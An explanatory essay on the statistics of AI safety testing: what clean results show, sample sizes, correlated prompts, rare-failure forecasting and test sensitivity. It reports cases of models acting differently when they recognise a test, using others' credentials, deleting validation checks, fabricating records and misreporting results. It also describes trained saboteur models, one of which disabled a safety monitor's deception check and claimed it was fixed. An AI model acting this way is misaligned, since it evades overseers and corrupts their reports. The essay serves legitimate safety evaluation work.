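# When an AI system has passed enough tests to be called safe enough

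## What it means to pass enough tests

Companies that build AI models test them before release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for bad conduct, such as lying to users, and they check that the protections around the model work. Outside organisations often run tests too. The model is released once someone decides that the results are good enough. No set of tests can cover everything that millions of users will ask of a model, so this decision always goes beyond the evidence. How far it may go is partly a question about AI and partly an old question in statistics and engineering about what people can conclude when tests find no fault.

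OpenAI faced such a decision in November 2026 with its new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, received access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In those findings, an early variant running without the separate filters that normally surround the model refused only 2.1% of requests to evade the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request, as the versions with full protections had done throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release.

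A test is a structured trial in which evaluators give the model questions, tasks or staged situations and score what it does. People in the field also call tests "evaluations", "evals" or "probes", but an activation probe is something different, a classifier that reads a model's internal states. A test battery is the whole set of tests on which a judgement about one system rests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied an earlier model, shows how varied a battery can be. It includes attempts to talk the model out of its rules, staged chances to deceive a user, tests of dangerous capability, and work by outside evaluators. A clean result is an outcome in which the fault or capability that the evaluators looked for did not appear, which can happen even when the test is useless.

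Certification would go further, with a recognised body formally finding that a system meets a fixed standard. Frontier AI has no such certification yet. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that no common standards govern how outside evaluators work with the companies, and that no law requires companies to use them. SecureBio got four business days to test an earlier Astra model, while AEF-1, a voluntary standard, describes at least 20 as often necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, though the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these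 fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had pledged. For now, developers judge their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to use by staff to public release.

A safety review cannot require that a system pose no risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) offers a usable definition of safety: the probability that the system causes a catastrophe, in a given setting and over a given period, is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. "Safe enough" then means a stated level of risk for a stated use. Test results cannot determine how low that level should be. GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the definition well, because nobody claimed that the model was harmless. OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, put it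 at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Without any biological safeguards, the same underlying model scored 69.8% on SecureBio's screening-evasion task. Releasing that unprotected version would have been a separate decision, and the protected version's test results would have done little to support it.

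A developer can make the wrong decision by releasing an unsafe system, which harms users and bystanders, or by holding back a safe one, which denies people its benefits. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding one that gives up when a task gets difficult. Waiting also costs money. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" after Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For any given set of tests, a stricter bar stops more unsafe systems but also more safe ones, so evaluators need better tests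 to reduce both errors. Wrongly withholding a safe model is also harder to detect, because it leaves no sign of a mistake, while a harmful release tends to lead to an incident report.

### Can it, does it, do the safeguards hold

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists capabilities and safeguards separately in its table of contents, which makes sense because a clean test result means something different for each.

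A capability test checks whether the model can do something dangerous. Evaluators choose the tasks from a threat model, which states who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and with what help from the system. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a review of industry practice, gives an example: if experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill is what stops novices from making biological weapons, then evaluators should find out whether the model can get a novice through laboratory protocols. A clean result means that the model failed the task. If it is sound, this result is powerful, because a model that lacks the ability to help with a weapon cannot do so even if its safeguards fail. But a model can also fail because of poor elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show what it can do. A clean capability result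 therefore deserves about as much trust as the elicitation used to get it.

A refusal doesn't show whether a model knows the answer, so SecureBio excluded refused questions from its knowledge scores. On the remaining questions in a test of practical virology, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. These scores can't support a claim that the model lacks the knowledge.

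A tendency test checks whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which other AI agents search for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, and fabricated records without telling the user. A clean result means that the model did none of this in the situations the evaluators staged, though it may be able to. The evaluators are relying on it to behave in use as it did in the test.

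There is some direct evidence on that bet. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in comparable real work. All six did worse in the test. Infobae reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether models respect warnings. The likely explanation is that the models' behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model guessed correctly that the test concerned warnings, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. A model that correctly guesses a test's purpose could therefore look better in the test than it is. The sample is small and the test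 cases only roughly match the real ones, so the study is better evidence that scores may not carry over to real work than evidence of the direction in which they err.

In a safeguard test, people try to get past a system's protections, which are its trained refusals, the filters on requests and answers, and monitoring. The testers assume that the model is capable and that somebody wants to misuse it. A clean result means that the attackers did not get through in the time they had, so it depends on them as well as on the system. Clymer and colleagues point out that the users of a released model may together put far more effort into breaking it than the evaluators did.

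Such a result also applies only to the exact configuration tested. With the filters on, every version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tried refused the screening-evasion task, and those results didn't show that the early model had nearly stopped refusing without the filters' help. SecureBio found this weakness because OpenAI had given it a version with one layer of safeguards switched off. The weakness mattered because attackers can sometimes get around filters and OpenAI can disable them for trusted customers. A refusal counts as success in a safeguard test but keeps a capability test from measuring what the model can do, so anyone who reads "the model did not help" in a results table has to know which kind of test it was.

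A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to bring together the results of different tests. Clymer and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. A fourth kind, for much more powerful systems, relies on the advice of other AIs. If a developer rates its own model as Critical in cybersecurity, the developer can no longer argue inability in that domain. The case then has to rest on tests of safeguards and tendencies that found no problem, and these are the results that depend most on who attacked the system and in what circumstances.

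### What one clean result does to a probability

Suppose that before running a test, an evaluator believes a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, meaning that its risk is above the stated level for the stated use. She might base this figure on the record of earlier models. The model then passes the test, as do all safe models and 20% of unsafe ones.

Of 1,000 models about which she would have said the same thing, 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe. All 800 safe models pass, along with 40 of the unsafe ones, so 40 of the 840 models that pass, or about 4.8%, are unsafe. One clean result therefore lowers her estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from one in five to about one in twenty-one.

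The same sum is easier to reuse in terms of odds, the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. Her prior odds, the odds before the test, are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe: here 0.2 divided by 1, or 0.2. The rule is then

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

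which gives 1 to 20, the same 4.8%.

A test result changes the evaluator's estimate only through its likelihood ratio. If 90% of unsafe models passed, the same clean result would lower her estimated probability that the model is unsafe only to about 18.4%, and the test would hardly be worth running. Her starting estimate also matters. A colleague who started at 50% would end at about 17% with the original test, so the two could disagree about release even if both had read the result correctly.

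A 4.8% chance that the model is unsafe doesn't settle whether it is safe enough, because an unsafe model may never cause a catastrophe. But even if only one unsafe model in ten caused one, the risk of catastrophe would be close to 0.5%, almost five times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example.

### Where the update goes wrong

The arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are questionable, especially the claim that only 20% of unsafe models would pass. Evaluators do not have hundreds of models with known faults from which to measure that rate.

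Testers may have run too few trials. Clymer and colleagues worry about inputs that are too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations will probably not appear in 1,000 trials, but it will appear about a hundred times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily.

Running more trials does not help if the test could not have shown the fault. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave an Anthropic model a staged task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice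 calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a test that the model can recognise as a test could run for a long time and mostly record good behaviour.

Some dangers also go untested. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a "Safety Index" that combines five tests, all of which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This is useful information, but a model could do very well on the index and still deceive its user about unfinished work, so a high score should not change the evaluator's estimate of how likely that kind of fault is.

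A second clean result justifies multiplying by 0.2 again only if the second test would still catch 80% of the unsafe models that passed the first. It may not, because tests can share a weakness and miss the same fault. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a second test that it also recognises adds very little evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and Mowshowitz concluded that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always recognise them.

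Finally, the evaluator may have reached a conclusion early and looked in only one place. Something close to this happened to peralice. The new model had seemed remarkably honest because peralice's wider benchmark showed almost no cheating in most of its environments. So when the automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them, read the model's own account of its work, and assumed the grader had bugs. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Without that closer look, peralice would have recorded those runs as false alarms.

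## How much a single clean result shows

One clean result can be enough, depending on how often an unsafe model would fail. If a fault would appear in at least one conversation in a hundred, several hundred trials without it are good evidence that the model doesn't have the fault at that rate. If it would appear once in a million conversations, a clean result from any practical number of trials would be weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. Before running a test, evaluators can estimate the lowest failure rate it could reliably detect.

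The calculation assumes that the test always detects the fault when it occurs, that the trials resemble real use, and that the outcome of one trial doesn't change the odds of the next. Real tests often break all of these assumptions, usually in ways that make a clean result weaker evidence, so the numbers are close to a best case.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial. It gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

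(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". In a 1995 paper, "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred", Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. At this level of confidence, a surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

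AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that complies with one such request in 1,000 is well below that bound and would pass the whole test 59% of the time, because 0.999^520 is about 0.59.

The 95% figure means that if the model's true rate were higher than 0.57%, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below 0.57%. To get a probability that the model is safe, an evaluator also needs a starting estimate, as in any other use of the odds rule.

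An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information to form the starting estimate, and warns that a cautious bound can backfire in later calculations. Suppose an old model failed three times in 1,000 trials and a new one has passed all of its first 100. The old model's upper bound is about 0.8% and the new one's is 3%, so anyone who ranked them by their bounds would prefer the old model, even though it has failed and the new one hasn't. Adding bounds together makes the result more cautious still, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If a model has no failures on separate 520-prompt tests for two different harms, the two bounds add up to about 1.2%. But the probability that both tests come out clean depends on the sum of the two failure rates, and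 it falls to 5% when that sum reaches about 0.58%, so adding the bounds gives twice the figure that the evidence supports.

### When a clean sheet moves the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to calculate what a developer can justifiably claim from a test of a given size. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security firm. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the paper's contribution is to apply it to the tests AI developers use.

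Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the model has some unacceptable harm rate p, or it has an acceptable rate, which in most of the examples is half of p. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who began with a 20% probability that the model was the worse of the two would end at about 16%. Her estimate changes little because both models would probably have passed. If the unacceptable rate is one in 100, the likelihood ratio is 0.073 and her estimate drops to 1.8%.

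For small p, the number of prompts needed to reach a given likelihood ratio is proportional to 1/p, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur's table of claims gives the number of clean, independent trials required, and the figures follow correctly from the formulas:

| What the clean result would support | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
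|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the model is the worse one halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A developer can use the rule of three to report an upper bound after a test of any size. Whether the test is large enough for the stronger claims depends on the column. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support every claim in the first column but only the claim that the odds have halved in the second. How far the odds should fall before release depends on the loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay.

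Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unacceptable harm rate is above about one in 72,000, and can cut them tenfold only if it is above about one in 22,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements.

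The choice to compare p with half of p has a limited effect on these numbers. If the acceptable model never failed, evaluators would need about half as many prompts. If its failure rate were only 10% lower than the unacceptable model's, they would need five times as many. In either case, a test that is a thousand times too small would still be too small.

Requiring zero failures can also be too strict. Suppose a failure rate of one in 100 is unacceptable, and an acceptable model fails once in 200 prompts. That model would get through a 520-prompt test without a failure only about 7% of the time, so a developer who required zero failures would hold back most such models. Evaluators who expect some failures even from an acceptable model should decide in advance how many to allow.

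Kaur also calculates when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a harm rate of about 0.13%. If the harm is rarer, the failure is stronger evidence. At a rate of one in 1,000, one failure would raise the evaluator's 20% to about 28%, while a clean result would lower it only to 16%. If the harm is more frequent, the clean result is stronger evidence. At one in 100, it provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

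That last figure is correct but could mislead. At a harm rate of one in 100, the worse model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than we would expect from either, so it is also evidence for the better model, though weaker than no failures at all. One failure counts against the model only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%. The rate must therefore be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to count against the model and a clean result to outweigh it. If the question is whether the model *can* produce some harmful output, a failure that evaluators can reproduce proves that it can. Kaur agrees that a clean result has almost no bearing on that question.

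Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the last one, which is harder to show than a bound on one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that a 520-prompt test would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and a safe model in 10%. One campaign that fails to break the model then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, about the same as 4,400 clean prompts would provide at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But if the team would also break the safe model 85% of the time, the ratio is only 2/3. In a real case, evaluators would have to measure the rate for unsafe models on a positive control, a model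 known to have the fault.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Safety engineers ran into the same limit long before anyone tested a language model. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy running around the clock would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

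They also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears, tracking how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause a failure, so each takes longer to find than the one before.

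These durations depend on how many inputs a system handles. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check a system with one input a day against the same standard in about 1.3 years. A popular AI model handles far more. Suppose it receives a million requests a day, each with the same small chance of leading to catastrophe, and that "safe enough" means a chance of catastrophe below 0.1% over a year. The chance per request must then be below about three in a trillion. By the rule of three, evaluators would need more than a trillion clean trials to show this from testing alone.

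Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what a clean record lets an observer predict. They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. The probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run for another 1,000 without one. The formula works for trials as well as hours. An evaluator who knows only that a model has passed 520 prompts should put the chance that it will handle a million similar requests without a failure at about 0.05%.

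Most people would find that far too pessimistic for a well-made product, because they know other things about it. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but they want evidence for that other knowledge. In one of their examples, the goal is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the developer can run only a thousand hours of testing. The assessor can conclude that the product meets this goal only by more or less believing it before the test begins.

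Such belief could come from a developer's record. If each of nine earlier products met the required standard, and the assessor started with no opinion about the developer's methods, the probability that the tenth will meet it is 10/11, or about 91%. That is useful support for a modest claim, but it leaves about a 9% chance that the product will fall short. The estimate also depends on the tenth product resembling the other nine, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. The assumption of similarity looks especially weak for AI models, since developers release new models largely because they can do things the old ones could not.

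Nearly twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to whether the testing equipment worked and could distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. The same doubt arises when AI evaluators use one model to grade thousands of another's answers. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being cited for a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had claimed only that each kind of evidence has a limit that depends on the system and the budget.

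The rarer a harm is, the more test driving it takes to show that driverless cars don't cause it more often than people do. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. The answer is 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again (3 divided by the death rate per mile). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than people.

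Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the distance Kalra and Paddock required. So a developer can collect this much evidence, but Waymo did so by putting driverless cars on the road first. The mileage supports the original claim only if it included no deaths and the driving software stayed much the same throughout.

### Why near-duplicate prompts count for less

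Test writers often produce prompts by rewording a smaller number of templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too, so the second refusal adds less information than the first. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be about as informative as the correlated ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

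Here m is the number of prompts in each family of near-duplicates, and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical).

Suppose a test has 520 prompts in 26 families of 20, with a modest ρ of 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the effective sample size is about 179, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.7% instead of the 0.58% for independent prompts. Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide for rare events and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. With the same inputs, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 1.1%, and under it an AI system with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 would pass about 75% of the time instead of 59%. If ρ were 1, the 520 prompts would amount to 26 trials, and the bound would be about 11%.

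The same issue arises when evaluators ask a model one question several times. Kaur discusses Anthropic's results for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic ran 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. This is good evidence of how many prompts can produce such responses. But users are exposed to individual answers, and readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful because Anthropic reported only the number of prompts. Similarly, an attacker who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred would greatly overstate the evidence.

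Evaluators seldom know ρ, and wrongly assuming independence can seriously mislead them. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied a safety system at a nuclear power plant and found that the assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test without failing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes one way this can happen. An error in the procedure that generates the test cases may prevent it from ever producing the inputs on which the system fails. Further clean trials may then only strengthen the suspicion that something is wrong with the test, while a few failures can leave an assessor more confident, because they show that the procedure can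 detect failures.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

All of these calculations record each trial only as a pass or a fail, which leaves out how likely the model was to fail. A model that refuses a request might comply on one attempt in fifty or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use that difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict failures that have not yet appeared.

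Researchers first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by repeating the query many times or, if the behaviour consists of one specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Most of the danger tends to come from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, so the researchers try to predict how high the highest one will be when the model receives many more queries.

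Jones and colleagues estimate how that maximum grows using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries needed to reach them, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. If the line fits, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

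Suppose the elicitation probability is about 0.03% for the riskiest of 100 queries and about 1.8% for the riskiest of 1,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm halves in size when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will succeed about 14% of the time and the riskiest of 100,000 about 37%. An evaluator who asked each of the 1,000 queries once might easily see no failures, even though the highest probability was already rising towards these levels.

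Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could forecast from a small sample and check against a larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error, taken on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250.

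The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and looked for a key term from the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. That is well below the accuracy anyone would want for a dangerous capability, but a pass-or-fail count of the same queries would have given the developer no forecast.

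They also tried it on misaligned behaviour, using multiple-choice questions in which one answer had the model seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself. They varied the system prompt, the instructions that tell a model what role to play. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt had yet made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error was 0.14, only slightly better than the bell curve's 0.18. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

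The method gets around Kaur's limit by collecting more information from each trial, but it relies on extrapolation. The experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the line could hold much further out, but they didn't check, because that would have meant generating millions or billions of queries. To go from 1,000 test queries to the trillion-trial standard, the line would have to hold over a range a million times wider than the one they tested. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of queries can give a noticeably different forecast.

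The forecasts also assume that real queries come from the same population as the test queries and that nobody adapts their attacks to the model, but people who want to misuse a model do adapt. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a certain phrase, and no test query contains it, even the ten riskiest queries may look harmless and the forecast will stay low. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, so that a developer can update the forecast with real queries and see whether the riskiest of them are getting closer to causing a failure.

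## Whether the tests could have caught an unsafe system

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the test was severe. A smoke alarm with a dead battery stays silent in a burning house, so its silence is no evidence that the house isn't on fire.

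The sample-size calculations above assume that a test records the fault whenever it occurs. To check that assumption, evaluators need to know how often the test flags unsafe systems and how often it flags safe ones.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

Sensitivity is the probability that a test flags a system that really has the fault. The false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a system that doesn't. A clean result means no flag, so its likelihood ratio is

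(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false alarm rate)

In the earlier example, the test flagged 80% of unsafe models and no safe ones, so a clean result had a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowered the evaluator's estimate that a model was unsafe from 20% to 4.8%. If the same test also flags 30% of safe models, the ratio rises to about 0.29 and a clean result lowers her estimate to 6.7%, which is only slightly worse. The false alarms have a larger effect on how reliable a flag is. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 160 of the 200 unsafe ones and 240 of the 800 safe ones, so 60% of the flagged models would be safe. A developer who keeps finding nothing wrong with flagged models may start to approve them with little scrutiny, and then the procedure as a whole catches fewer unsafe ones.

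If the test flagged 80% of safe models as well as 80% of unsafe ones, a clean result would be equally likely from either and so would be no evidence of safety. Kaur considers the attack success rate a poor measure of a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) because it leaves out how often the team would also break a safe model.

High sensitivity isn't enough to make a clean result informative. A procedure that flags 90% of models, whether or not they are safe, would probably have flagged an unsafe one, which satisfies the short definition of severity. But Mayo's full definition also requires the result to fit the claim, and a clean result that is equally likely from a safe or an unsafe model doesn't usefully fit the claim that the model is safe.

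### Positive controls

To work out a test's sensitivity, evaluators need to run it on a positive control, a system known to have the fault, because a series of clean results can't show how sensitive the test is. Medical laboratories routinely do this when they test for a virus, by including a sample known to contain the virus's genetic material. If that sample comes back negative, the run has failed and they discard its other negative results. Evaluators can work out the false alarm rate in the same way, using a negative control, a system known to lack the fault.

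SecureBio accidentally got a positive control when it tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had nearly stopped refusing. That result showed that the test could detect a model that complied, which made the updated variant's clean result stronger evidence.

Most faults don't turn up so conveniently, so researchers train models to have them. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build these models but almost never report how often their tests catch the faults. The false alarm rate is harder to measure, because nobody can be certain that a supposedly safe model is safe. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible rate, which understates the evidence for safety from a clean result.

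A few controls give only a rough estimate of a test's sensitivity. A test that catches three out of three faulty models could still have a sensitivity as low as 37%, since a test that poor would catch all three about 5% of the time.

### Anthropic's blind audit

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of Claude, so a model that sabotaged this work could do a lot of harm. Before releasing a model, the company runs an alignment audit, a search for signs that the model acts against its developers or users. Anthropic has cited these audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit would have found a saboteur.

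The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal systems, and trained three saboteurs from it using records of real work at the company. The training answers came from a model that was instructed to sabotage the work subtly for two of the saboteurs, and to do as much harm as possible for the third. They also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on invented documents that gave it a motive. The two benign models were the starting version and a version trained only on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

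The researchers then checked that the faults were present. On internal coding tasks, an automated grader found blatant sabotage by all three saboteurs and none by the benign models. On ordinary customers' coding tasks, the two subtle saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of responses.

The audit began with Petri, an AI agent that stages situations for a model and scores how it behaves. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, each describing a situation to stage. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model a probability below 50%.

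Some of the evidence was obvious. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, edited it so that it no longer looked for deception, then reported that it was fixed. Another correctly refused to release a model without authorisation, and an evaluator who scored only the visible answer would have passed it. But in its private reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered whether the request was a test.

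Without Bowman, Petri's automated audit would have caught only the saboteur trained to do maximum harm. Petri almost always flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, but left it out of its overall report. Those two saboteurs' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in various minor ways. Rare events barely change an average, so if each transcript gets a score of up to 10, ten transcripts with the maximum score raise the average of 2,100 by less than 0.05. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those Petri had rated as bizarre.

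The difference greatly affects how much a clean result should lower the estimated risk. The rule that gave a 10/11 chance to a developer with nine good products adds one to the successes and two to the trials. For the full audit, it gives an estimated sensitivity of 4/5 and a false alarm rate of 1/4. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.27, which would lower a 20% estimate that a model is a saboteur to about 6%. The automated auditor alone caught one of the three saboteurs, so its estimated sensitivity is 2/5, and a clean result would lower the same estimate only to about 17%. Five models are too few for precise figures, but the same transcripts clearly supported very different conclusions depending on who read them and how.

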